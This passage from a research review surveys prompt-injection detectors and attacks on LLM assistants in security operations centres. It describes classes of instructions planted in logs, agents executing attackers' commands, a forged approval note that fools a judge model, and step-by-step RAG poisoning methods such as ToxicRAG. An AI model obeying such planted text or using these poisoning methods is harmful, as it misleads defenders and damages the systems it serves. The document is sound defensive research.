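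This is a serious problem for security staff because those requests are part of their job. They paste phishing emails into prompts, summarise reports that quote malicious instructions, and write procedures as lists of commands. If 500 of the 10,000 daily texts were like the public prompts in the benchmark, a 31% false-positive rate would produce 155 false alarms from those texts alone. The real number could be much lower, since Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke mistakes and warn against treating the rates as forecasts. When Shire and Kim wrapped a sample of the harmless stress prompts in JSON, the DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of them, compared with 38% of the full set without wrapping.

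Shire and Kim tried to reduce false positives by adding 419 specially written, harmless security prompts to the training data and retraining. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The detector had apparently learned the style of the new examples. Training on real security conversations, which a SOC has plenty of, might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test this.

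### One threshold carried to other text

A SOC normally sets a detector's threshold on one collection of texts and then applies it to whatever arrives. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how well this works for ProtectAI v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on a public collection of direct prompts, then applied it unchanged to five test sets, the first of which was that same collection.

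| Test set | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections: missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams or misinformation planted in documents: missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task: missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules): missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmless prompts containing typical attack words: wrongly flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% |

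So the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97% with no change to any detector. On harmless emails and tables, the threshold that was supposed to give a 1% false-positive rate gave 40% for ProtectAI v2 and 15% for the larger Prompt Guard. ProtectAI v2 scored these documents so high that lowering its false-positive rate to 1% required a threshold of essentially 1, at which it missed at least 98% of the attacks.

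Every detector did worst on instructions with no harmful words, such as an order to reply in code or in another language. ProtectAI v2 gave such instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own but 0.07 inside a document. To check whether length was the cause, Biswas surrounded them with 600 characters of either normal document text or meaningless padding. They scored 0.007 in the document text and 0.60 in the padding, so the ordinary text hid the attack. A forged administrator's note about approved testing would also be hard to detect, because its words and surroundings both look harmless.

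### Low scores on missed attacks

Biswas also asked how wrong the scores were when a detector missed an attack. The measure is called severity, S. If M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the score of attack i, then

S = (1 / |M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks in M.

Three missed attacks with scores of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.009 have a severity of 0.995. A value near 1 means that the program scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00, although the miss rate varied widely between tests.

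This number is less striking than it looks, because a missed attack must score below the threshold and the thresholds were tiny, from 0.004 to 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks averaged only 0.001 to 0.007, mostly well below the threshold. These scores do rule out one popular safeguard, having a person review the texts that the detector is unsure about, because a text that scores 0.005 would never reach the reviewer.

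Researchers often check whether a detector's scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the texts it scores at 0.1 are attacks, and so on for other scores. To measure calibration error, they usually group texts by score, compare each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

The larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.062, which would normally count as good, on a set of 60 documents with planted scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 0.907, because the detector gave them an average score of only about 0.09, when a perfect average would be 1.

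Including the harmless documents in the average hides the detector's large error on attacks. Attacks made up 60 of the 838 documents, so if the detector had no error on the harmless ones, its average error would be about 0.907 × 60 / 838 = 0.065. With ten times as many harmless documents, the average would drop to about 0.007, although the error on attacks would be the same. The average error can therefore look low in a SOC because attacks are rare there.

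A poorly calibrated detector can still catch most attacks. With its threshold of 0.004, this one caught 47 of the 60, but it also flagged 15% of the harmless documents. Poor calibration is dangerous when an analyst or a program treats a score of 0.09 as a 9% chance of an attack.

### Different tests, different winners

The ranking of detectors can also depend on the test prompts and the measure used. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts and tested them on three outside collections. One collection combined attacks with harmless prompts full of typical attack words. There, a simple word-counting detector had the best F1 score averaged over attacks and harmless prompts, at 0.81 against 0.73 for DeBERTa. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, DeBERTa caught 35% of the attacks and the word counter 23%.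 DeBERTa's detection rate varied a lot with the choice of training prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On a broader collection of harmful requests, DeBERTa was ahead on both measures.

ProtectAI v2 appears in four of these studies (in Akinrele and Gowda's as part of a toolkit called LLM Guard), and its results differ enormously:

| Test of ProtectAI v2 | Threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
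| Ordinary test prompts (Shire and Kim) | Default of 0.5 | 86% |
| Task-changing instructions in documents (Biswas) | Set for 1% false positives on other text | 31% |
| Conventional injections (Akinrele and Gowda) | 5% false positives | 33% |
| Attacks among harmless prompts with attack words (Akinrele and Gowda) | 5% false positives | 0.3% |
| Instructions in an agent's tool outputs (Liu) | 1% false positives | 0.5% |

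A vendor could quote the first row and a critic the last, and both would be accurate.

Training data accounts for some of these differences. Liu compared detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code, and on the tool outputs of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the BIPIA attacks but 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, though not the attacks in this test.

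PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks were inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the texts with attacks from its training data and 56% of the texts with other attacks. So training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a more general version of the problem in classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin trained them on 18 collections of texts and measured the chance that a random attack would score higher than a random harmless text. This was 99.6% when the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, but 91.2% when they came from a collection left out of training. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five only harmless texts, so recognising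 a text's source was often enough to classify it correctly. A separate classifier could identify the source 97% of the time.

Comparisons can also mislead because each product has its own threshold. On one benchmark, Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had an F1 of 80.9% and Gate had 74.6%. But Lakera's result came with a false-positive rate of 29.5%. When Goehausen and Sousa allowed Gate the same rate, its F1 rose to 83.9% and it came out ahead. (A SOC could use neither at that setting, since it would mean almost 3,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example.)

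Matching false-positive rates is a fairer method, but the comparison still isn't neutral. Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's matched threshold on the same texts they then used to score it, which they admit slightly inflates the result. Gate had also trained on other texts from the same 16 collections, an arrangement that inflated scores in Fomin's experiment.

### The case for a cheap first layer

Even so, a well-chosen detector can be worth having. The best one in Liu's tests, released by Horizon-Labs in 2026, caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench with a false positive rate of 1%. At its default threshold, it flagged none of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% of those in τ-bench. Its training data included no attacks from either benchmark, but did include instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. It caught only 38% of the attacks in BIPIA.

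Detectors are also fast. Gate's median time was 53 milliseconds because about 90% of requests needed only its first stage. The rest took around 600 milliseconds. A large general model costs more and isn't necessarily better. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of web pages, a specialised detector with 0.8 billion parameters had a higher F1 than every general model tested, including Claude Opus 5.5.

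Another weakness of using a general model as a detector is that it can follow instructions in the text it is judging. Biswas added a note to about 210 malicious texts saying that they had been verified as safe and telling the judge to answer "No". A judge built on Qwen2.5-7B then missed 31 attacks it had previously caught, and caught 10 it had previously missed. The same note made ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 each flag over 100 more attacks, because it contained the kind of wording they react to.

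A separate check can help even when the main model is good at recognising attacks. *BrowseSafe++* compared how models behaved during a task with how they classified the same pages in a detection test. In 74% of cases where a model obeyed a planted instruction, that model had flagged the page as an attack in the detection test.

A SOC can also reduce the disruption from false alarms. The software could keep a flagged log entry instead of deleting it, and withdraw the model's permission to close the associated alert. A false alarm would then add one ordinary review, and an attacker couldn't make evidence disappear by setting off the detector. This would complement the design restrictions on what a model may do, and Liu likewise recommends detectors only in combination with such restrictions.

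A SOC choosing a detector can start by running each candidate on its own old logs, tickets and reports. Estimating the false-positive rate requires only text that is very probably harmless. Liu found that detectors' false-positive rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but their rates on ordinary prose didn't predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change.

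The share of attacks caught is much harder to estimate. Fixed datasets can give only an optimistic figure because their attacks don't change in response to the detector, whereas real attackers can reword a text until it passes. Most datasets also record only whether a detector flagged an attack, not whether the attack would have worked. Biswas checked this by giving the planted instructions to two small language models. About 40% of the instructions worked, and those the detectors missed were about as likely to work as those they caught.

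The test material also has gaps. Goehausen and Sousa list several for Gate, including documents longer than about 8 kilobytes, specialist language, and instructions that sit in a document store until a later request retrieves them. All of these are common in threat-intelligence work. None of the main test sets consists of security logs, which even the large cloud providers' detectors have failed on.

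## Experiments with instructions planted in security logs

A company can reject an email or block a website, but its log collector has to record what strangers send because the SOC wants to see hostile requests. Several teams have measured what happens when attackers fill log fields with text aimed at a language model. Direct orders to the model now mostly fail, but false approvals, forged log structure and invented repair advice often work, and the common detectors miss nearly all of them.

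### Getting text into a log

Attackers can dependably plant instructions in logs by triggering errors. They need no special access, because an application that fails on a user's input typically copies that input into the error it logs (Shah, 2026, *LogJack*). In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues automated this method against agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Their program explores a website's public pages, then sends malformed requests with the planted text in every field it can alter. On a test social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 log entries and other records. The burst of errors also raised an alert, which started the agent that reads the logs. The attacker didn't need to know which fields the site records or which model reads them.

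Pandey and Bhujang sort planted texts into four classes:

- **Direct override:** an order to disregard earlier instructions.
- **False authority:** a note that claims to come from a SOC administrator or team lead who has approved the entry.
- **Forged structure:** an imitation of the markers that end a log entry, followed by an invented verdict, as if the analysis were already over.
- **Obfuscation:** an instruction made to look like encoded or machine-generated text.

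An attacker can also split a text over several log entries, so that no single entry looks suspicious. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that this succeeded 76.4% of the time. Besides texts meant to hide an attack, they tested texts meant to create false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, adds texts that stop the model from reaching any conclusion.

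### Verdicts and summaries

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on synthetic logs. Each condition had 80 harmless logs and 120 logs of attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, with a planted text added to one field of every attack log. The model had to classify the log, summarise it or recommend a response. It did so with no defence or with one of three simple ones:

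- **Field labels:** tags around each field, plus a statement that the contents are untrusted data.
- **Keyword filter:** the same labels, plus a program that replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads them.
- **Restricted output:** the same labels, plus a fixed list of permitted verdicts or pre-written sentences.

The 48 conditions combine four classes of text, three tasks and four levels of defence. The average success rate of the planted instructions fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with restricted output.

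These averages make the model look safer than it is, because half of the attack classes barely worked. Obfuscated texts never succeeded, and direct overrides never changed a classification. Counting only false authority and forged structure, the average was about 51% with no defence and roughly 23% with either the filter or restricted output. A competent attacker would choose the best class for the task, which gives these success rates:

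| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Field labels | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and restricted output | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Differences of less than about nine points could be chance. The rise in the first column from 17% to 33% is probably real, which is odd because restricting the output was supposed to add protection. False authority caused the rise. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model forced to choose from a short list defers more readily to the supposed administrator, but they didn't test this.

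The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. The 96% comes from forged structure. The model can go wrong in more ways in a summary than in a classification, because it has to decide which evidence to mention and how strongly to word it. In one case it described an obvious SQL injection as routine traffic.

In the 96% condition, searching the output for the word "benign" would have caught almost none of these failures, because 0% of the summaries explicitly labelled the log benign. The failed summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A SOC would have to check for missing information, for instance whether the summary still mentions the rule that raised the alert.

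Even a small downgrade can help an attacker. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of reassuring text hidden in malware files, points out that analysts work through "malicious" verdicts before "suspicious" ones, so a file that drops one level waits longer for review. Such downgrades were rare in Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, at under 8% in every condition.

The experiments also compared GPT-4o-mini with a simulated analyst, a simple program that produces verdicts at rates based on earlier research. The program is free to run and always gives the same answers, so it is useful for debugging, but it predicted GPT-4o-mini's results poorly. It predicted a 92% success rate for direct overrides on undefended classification, but the actual rate was 0%. Across the conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.22 for classification and 0.47 for recommended responses, where 1 would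 be perfect. The earlier research was done when direct overrides worked, and developers have presumably trained models to reject them since.

Testing an assistant with well-known attack phrases can mislead a SOC. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten such phrases in their easiest setting. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of the runs. Their own attack gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors, followed by a "fix" such as installing an old, vulnerable version of a program. Agents using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 adopted this fix in 90% of 180 trials. Some also added true details about the server that the attacker hadn't supplied, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

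### Agents that run commands from logs

Shah's LogJack benchmark tests the next step, whether an agent acts on what it reads. It contains 42 texts, 32 of them attacks and 10 harmless controls, placed in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Six of the attacks try to make the agent download or run an attacker's code. The eight models tested could read the logs and issue commands, but the test software intercepted the commands before they ran. Each model received every text five times, which gave 160 attack trials per model.

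In the main condition, the developer's instructions told the model that it could investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
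| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

How well a planted instruction was disguised strongly affected whether models followed it. In five trials of each text, GPT-4o never followed a blatant one but always followed one that cited a fictitious company procedure. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was that the logs documented the solution.

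The two Claude models detected most of the attacks, but detecting an attack didn't reliably stop them from running dangerous commands. Sonnet never ran a planted command exactly as written, but it ran a dangerous command of its own in 19% of the attack trials. It ran none on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. The evidence for Opus is less clear because it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on attacks. Some of those commands may have come from a tendency to make repairs rather than from the planted text. In response to one planted text, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised and removed a web address meant for stealing data, but ran the rest of the attacker's command, which changed a production setting.

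Shah then added an instruction to investigate and report without carrying out any fixes. Exact execution of planted commands fell to 30% for Llama, 1.9% for Gemini and below 1% for the other six. No model ran a dangerous command on the harmless logs. This short addition had a larger effect than most of the defences in this section, but it doesn't guarantee safety, as Llama's result shows. An agent with no tools for making changes can't run the commands, and Shah recommends removing any tools the job doesn't need.

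A read-only agent can still give bad advice, and a person who trusts its report may act on it. LogJack counted only the commands that models tried to run, whereas Pasquini and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the agent merely recommended the attacker's fix.

### Detectors on log text

Shah also ran four detectors on the logs and commands, recording their results without letting them block anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, the most blatant one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's open detector caught 1 and also flagged a harmless control. The AWS product doesn't inspect what tools return, so it never examined the logs.

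The detectors flagged the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error traces apparently made the attacks look like ordinary operations text, much as normal document text hid the instructions in Biswas's tests. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its bug-reporting programme doesn't cover ways around its AI safety filters.

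One possible remedy is to run the detector on each field separately. This might still miss the false repair advice, which reads like a fault report and doesn't tell the model to disobey anyone. Pasquini and colleagues checked their logs line by line with three detectors. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel, a research detector trained against attackers who adapt, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean lines, so a SOC that tracked only false alarms would have thought they worked well.

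### Comparing the practical checks

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared several checks on the same tasks. Agents built on three small open models read tickets, alerts and logs from network operations and chose one tool to use. Some contained orders, false approvals or fake emergencies. The table shows how often an unsafe action got through in 240 attack trials.

| Check | Unsafe actions |
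|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety warning in the instructions | 25.6% |
| Repeated safety reminders | 21.7% |
| Marking the untrusted text | 18.3% |
| Second model call that judges the action without seeing the untrusted text | 10.0% |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% |
| Comparison with the official approval record | 0% |

Marking untrusted text takes little effort and clearly helps, both in this test and in Pandey and Bhujang's. However, it leaves too many failures to be the only protection for an agent that can change a network, and it did little for summaries. *ALIBI* recommends more detailed labels that distinguish facts the system has verified from strings an attacker could have written, so that a model can treat a reassuring note as an unverified claim.

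Filters depend on recognising the attack. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) put a filter inside the SIEM that moves suspicious strings into a separate field and keeps the rest of the alert. It looks for known patterns such as direct overrides, which GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored anyway. A filter that checks one entry at a time also misses attacks split across several.

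Pasquini and colleagues avoid the recognition problem by removing everything an outsider could have written. Before deployment, their software sends a unique marker through every public input it can find and searches the logs to see which fields contain it. It then replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user caused a hundred errors. Human analysts keep the original log. None of the attacks from the earlier trials worked against this defence. In 36 runs on ordinary faults, the agent solved 17 with the placeholders and 18 without them.

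This is the most impressive result of any input check here, but it may not carry over to a SOC. A server fault seldom depends on what a user typed, but the text in a web address may be the only sign of an SQL injection. A SOC could run ordinary detection rules on the address and tell the model only which rule matched. The model then could not find attacks that no rule covers, which is part of the reason for using a model. The method also fails if the setup misses a field.

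Restricting a model's outputs prevents some kinds of damage. A model limited to a few actions can't issue a new command, and software can easily check its answer. But one of the permitted options may still help the intruder, such as "benign" among the permitted verdicts, or "none" in the list that Gazani and colleagues use, where the other options are to block an address, delete a file or stop a process.

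Validating commands works best when a source outside the log can establish whether an action is legitimate. In NetInjectBench, the successful check compared each configuration change with the approved device, the exact change and the agreed time. A false approval in a ticket had no effect, because the software never consulted the ticket. The check allowed every approved change, whereas the outright ban blocked them all. The zero result nearly follows from the test's assumption that attackers can't alter the approval record. The check also doesn't help with triage, because a policy engine has no equivalent record of whether an alert is harmless.

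Karanjai and colleagues tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of them adversarial. With no defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Input filters, stricter instructions and output checks together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. The undefended rate is far above the 26.6% that Pandey and Bhujang found, but the two studies used different models, goals and attacks, so neither figure predicts how often an attack would work in a particular SOC.

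### Real logs and newer models

Nearly all of these logs are synthetic or come from test applications. Real log systems cut off long fields, change characters and rearrange entries, any of which could make a planted instruction less effective or, less often, more effective. Encoding may have had this effect in one of Pasquini and colleagues' three applications. The attacker could plant text only in its records of requested web addresses, where encoding mangled it, and the attack succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% on the social network. Seymour's poster describes a more direct test, which follows attacker-written fields through a production SIEM to see which ones reach an agent and steer it.

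Most of the models are also old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the newest in LogJack, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, have several successors. The closest to a replication on a current model is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which tested Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite as triage models in a simulated company. Canale told both models to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed instructions planted in fields that an attacker could write caused flash-lite to close one real attack as benign, but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

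Cover stories, which describe the attacker's activity as legitimate without addressing the model, were harder to resist. For example, an attacker might put a ticket number in the field where staff justify unusual access. With no planted text, Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks. A single cover story made it close 17% of the other 24, and flash-lite closed 22% of the 27 it had previously kept open. Telling a model to treat the field as data helps little, because the false justification is data, and honest engineers fill in the same field in much the same words.

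## Experiments with false or poisoned sources

The cover stories that misled Canale's triage models were a few words in a log field. A planted document can contain a longer cover story, supported by invented evidence, and may reach every SOC whose software searches for the subject. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists some of the places where attackers can plant documents, including Wikipedia, indexed web pages, company wikis and imported third-party collections. Threat-intelligence software also gathers material from social networks, forums and blogs (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, *False Alarms, Real Damage*, 2025). Most of the planted documents in this section contain false statements rather than instructions to the model.

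### Being retrieved and being believed

A planted document must meet what Mu and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For retrieval, it must match the question closely enough to rank among the top k passages. For generation, it must then outweigh the other passages and whatever the model learned in training.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack designed around these two conditions. To get each planted text retrieved, the attack's code simply puts the target question at the start, which helps the text score as a close match, according to Kumar and Sahaym (2026) in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The rest of the text is generated to support the attacker's answer. With five such texts per question added to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

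Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, published in September, needed only one document per question. Their method works like this:

1. A language model states the accepted answer, and the attacker chooses a wrong one.
2. The model invents events that supposedly made the accepted answer obsolete, and about 15 institutions that now endorse the wrong one.
3. The model combines these into a paragraph of up to 220 words.
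4. A model answers the question from that paragraph alone. If it doesn't give the wrong answer, the software has the paragraph rewritten, at most twice.

In one example, the document states that cast lists used to credit Greg Wise with a part in the film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued studio contracts gave the part to Hugh Grant. An attacker could similarly claim that security companies once flagged a domain but have since cleared it.

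Lu and colleagues compared this with PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document per question, on three public question sets and four small models.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG: planted text ranked first | PoisonedRAG: attack success | ToxicRAG: planted text ranked first | ToxicRAG: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 90% | 30–46% | 47% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 22–46% | 71% | 74–80% |
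| MS MARCO | 79% | 34–43% | 61% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG's documents ranked first more often but changed the models' answers less often, so a SOC that checks only which document ranked first would misjudge the danger.

The percentages probably don't carry over to a real system. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues added 100 planted documents to an index with only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so nearly half the documents were planted. The MS MARCO index had 9,139 genuine passages, and the retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of the questions. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers tested no defences.

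Poisoning is also harder in real retrieval systems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out that these systems cut documents into passages, which can split a planted text, and that people don't word questions exactly as the attacker expected. In their tests, slight rewording could halve an attack's effectiveness. They then trained a model to write poisoned text that withstands both problems, and it was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at planting false facts. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that having more genuine documents with the right answer also significantly weakened poisoning, although attacks optimised to work with a single text held up well.

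Software can also try to recognise planted documents from their content. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt one such filter, RAGuard, and ran it on PoisonedRAG's own passages, which begin with a copy of the user's question. It missed 19% of them. When they deleted the copied question and changed nothing else, it missed 76%, although the retriever still returned 93% of the passages. The filter had therefore relied heavily on the copied question, which any attacker can leave out. Of the 21 published evaluations of defences that Kumar and Sahaym examined, at least 8 used poisoned passages containing the copied question, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

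### False write-ups in a security agent's library

The experiments so far used general knowledge questions. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, June 2026) tested security agents that look for weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them, as penetration testers do. The agents can search a library of 8,651 write-ups explaining how people solved similar problems.

The researchers wrote false write-ups for 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. They counted an attack as successful if the agent adopted the false write-up, meaning that its plan depended on a claim found only there. In some runs they gave the agent the false write-up with the challenge files, to test whether the agent would believe it. In others they put it in the library and let the agent search, removing correct write-ups where necessary. When no correct write-up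 was available alongside the false one, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false one in all nine challenges tried, and Claude did so in all five.

Adoption was not universal across the whole study, though, and the researchers explain the difference by what the agent could check. They sort claims into three levels:

- **Checkable in local files.** The source code or configuration in front of the agent settles the matter. Agents almost always rejected false claims of this kind.
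- **Checkable from the model's knowledge.** The files don't settle the matter, but the model may have learned enough in training to recognise the claim as false. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some of these claims that the older Opus 4 had adopted.
- **Dependent on runtime behaviour.** The truth depends on what an outside component does when it runs, such as how a system library interprets an internet address written in an unusual format. Every model tested adopted these.

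The results for real vulnerabilities were similar. Three of them, including the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, are well documented and were covered in Opus 4.6's training data, and the model adopted none of the false claims about them. The other eight became public after its training data ended. For seven of these, in products such as SharePoint, OpenSSL and the web framework React, it adopted the false claims 100% of the time. For the eighth, a flaw in the database Redis, it had enough information about the software's internals to reject a claim that an earlier model had adopted.

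The levels explain less of the contrast between 0% and 100% than they seem to. Park and colleagues assigned them to the real vulnerabilities partly by looking at which claims the model adopted, so it's unsurprising that the model adopted the claims in the third level. The level also depends on the set-up. In one challenge, agents adopted a false claim about a database when they had only the write-up, but rejected it in a full run after finding code that contradicted it. The safer conclusion is that the model resisted false claims about subjects it had learned about and mostly accepted them about subjects that were new to it. Later models will have learned about these seven vulnerabilities, but they will still face new ones.

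For a SOC, the most worrying result is being wrongly told that a vulnerability is harmless. Many of the false write-ups presented the vulnerability as real, then described a built-in protection that supposedly made it harmless. ToxicRAG's documents also start with the truth and then replace it with a false claim. An assistant that accepted the false write-ups could lower the priority of an urgent patch. Invented measurements and a first-person account of solving the problem also seemed to make these write-ups more persuasive.

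### Why second opinions help, and when they can't

In one of two remedies they tried, Park and colleagues instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available files from those it couldn't. On five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, adoption of the false claim fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero. The agent labelled the claim as unverified and went back to the source code.

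The agent had source code to check. If a blog post were the only evidence in an investigation, the same instruction would make the agent more cautious but wouldn't help it determine whether the post was true.

The other remedy was to retrieve several sources and compare them. Where correct documents existed, this substantially reduced adoption of the false claim, because the false document was no longer the only account available. If no correct document exists yet, a wider search returns only more weak material. The voting methods described earlier have the same problem.

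An attacker can also supply the second source used to confirm a claim. *GuardRAG* (2026) points out that coordinated false documents reinforce one another and can dominate what a system retrieves. Its defence removes groups of retrieved passages that are suspiciously similar in meaning. In the first days of a real attack campaign, however, honest reports may also be very similar, because many outlets repeat a single company's findings.

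One vulnerability in the study, the React flaw known as React2Shell, shows how bad early sources can be even without deliberate poisoning. The flaw became public on 3 December 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which reviews published exploits by hand, found that the first wave was almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, reports in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that a genuine public exploit began to circulate after about 30 hours. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub and blocked 127. Many attackers also tried public exploits that don't work in practice, according to AWS observations reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*.

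An assistant that searched GitHub on the first day could therefore have compared five exploits that agreed with one another but were all wrong. It might have concluded that the flaw was hard to exploit. Waiting a day would have helped, but a SOC can't always wait that long to decide whether to patch.

None of the agents in Park and colleagues' study tried to check the exact software version or run an experiment, although either might have settled some of the runtime claims. A SOC with a test machine could run such checks. Where it can't, Park and colleagues recommend that the agent treat any plan that relies mainly on one unverifiable claim as provisional, and either look for more evidence or pass the decision to a person.

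### AuthRank's scores for sources

A SOC can check where a document came from even when nobody can yet verify what it says. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to threat intelligence, using a scoring method that borrows from PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

Blog posts and threat reports rarely cite each other formally, so AuthRank infers the citations. For each pair of documents whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.5, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how far the later document continues the discussion in the earlier one. This rating becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one. A report that contradicts an earlier one should get no link to it, which is an advantage over formal citations, since authors often cite work to refute it.

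Each document dᵢ then gets an authority score α:

α(dᵢ) = (1 − β) / n + β Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) α(dⱼ)

Here n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from document j to document i. The outer sum covers every document that links to dᵢ, and the inner sum covers all of document j's outgoing links. Every document starts with the same small score, then receives a share of the score of each document that links to it.

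Suppose a collection has four documents. Two recent reports, B and C, each link only to an older report, A. Nothing links to X, an attacker's blog post. Every document starts with 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375, and B, C and X get nothing more. A also receives 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375), or about 0.064, for a total of about 0.101.

Old reports have had more time to collect links, so AuthRank reduces their scores. A document keeps its full score for a set period, then loses a fixed percentage of that full score each month (1% in the researchers' tests). If the period is 12 months and A is three years old, A keeps 76% of its score, or about 0.077, which is still twice X's score.

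AuthRank then adds a credibility score for the author, which is the average score of that author's earlier documents. This is meant to help new reports by established authors. Without it, B and C would score no higher than X, even though they are honest. Finally, the software rescales the totals so that the lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1.

When an analyst asks a question, the retriever first finds twice as many passages as it needs, choosing them by similarity as usual. It then ranks them by AuthRank score and keeps the top half. Similarity comes first so that a famous but irrelevant report can't push out everything else. The model also receives the scores, with instructions to take them into account.

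Jia and colleagues tested a scenario in which an attacker prepares a false source before the malware runs. The attacker registers a domain with a name that suggests Windows updates and writes a blog post about it under the name of an invented security chief. The post describes an investigation, concludes that the domain delivers updates for a browser extension, and advises readers to suppress alerts about it. It also says that VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products, shows no detections.

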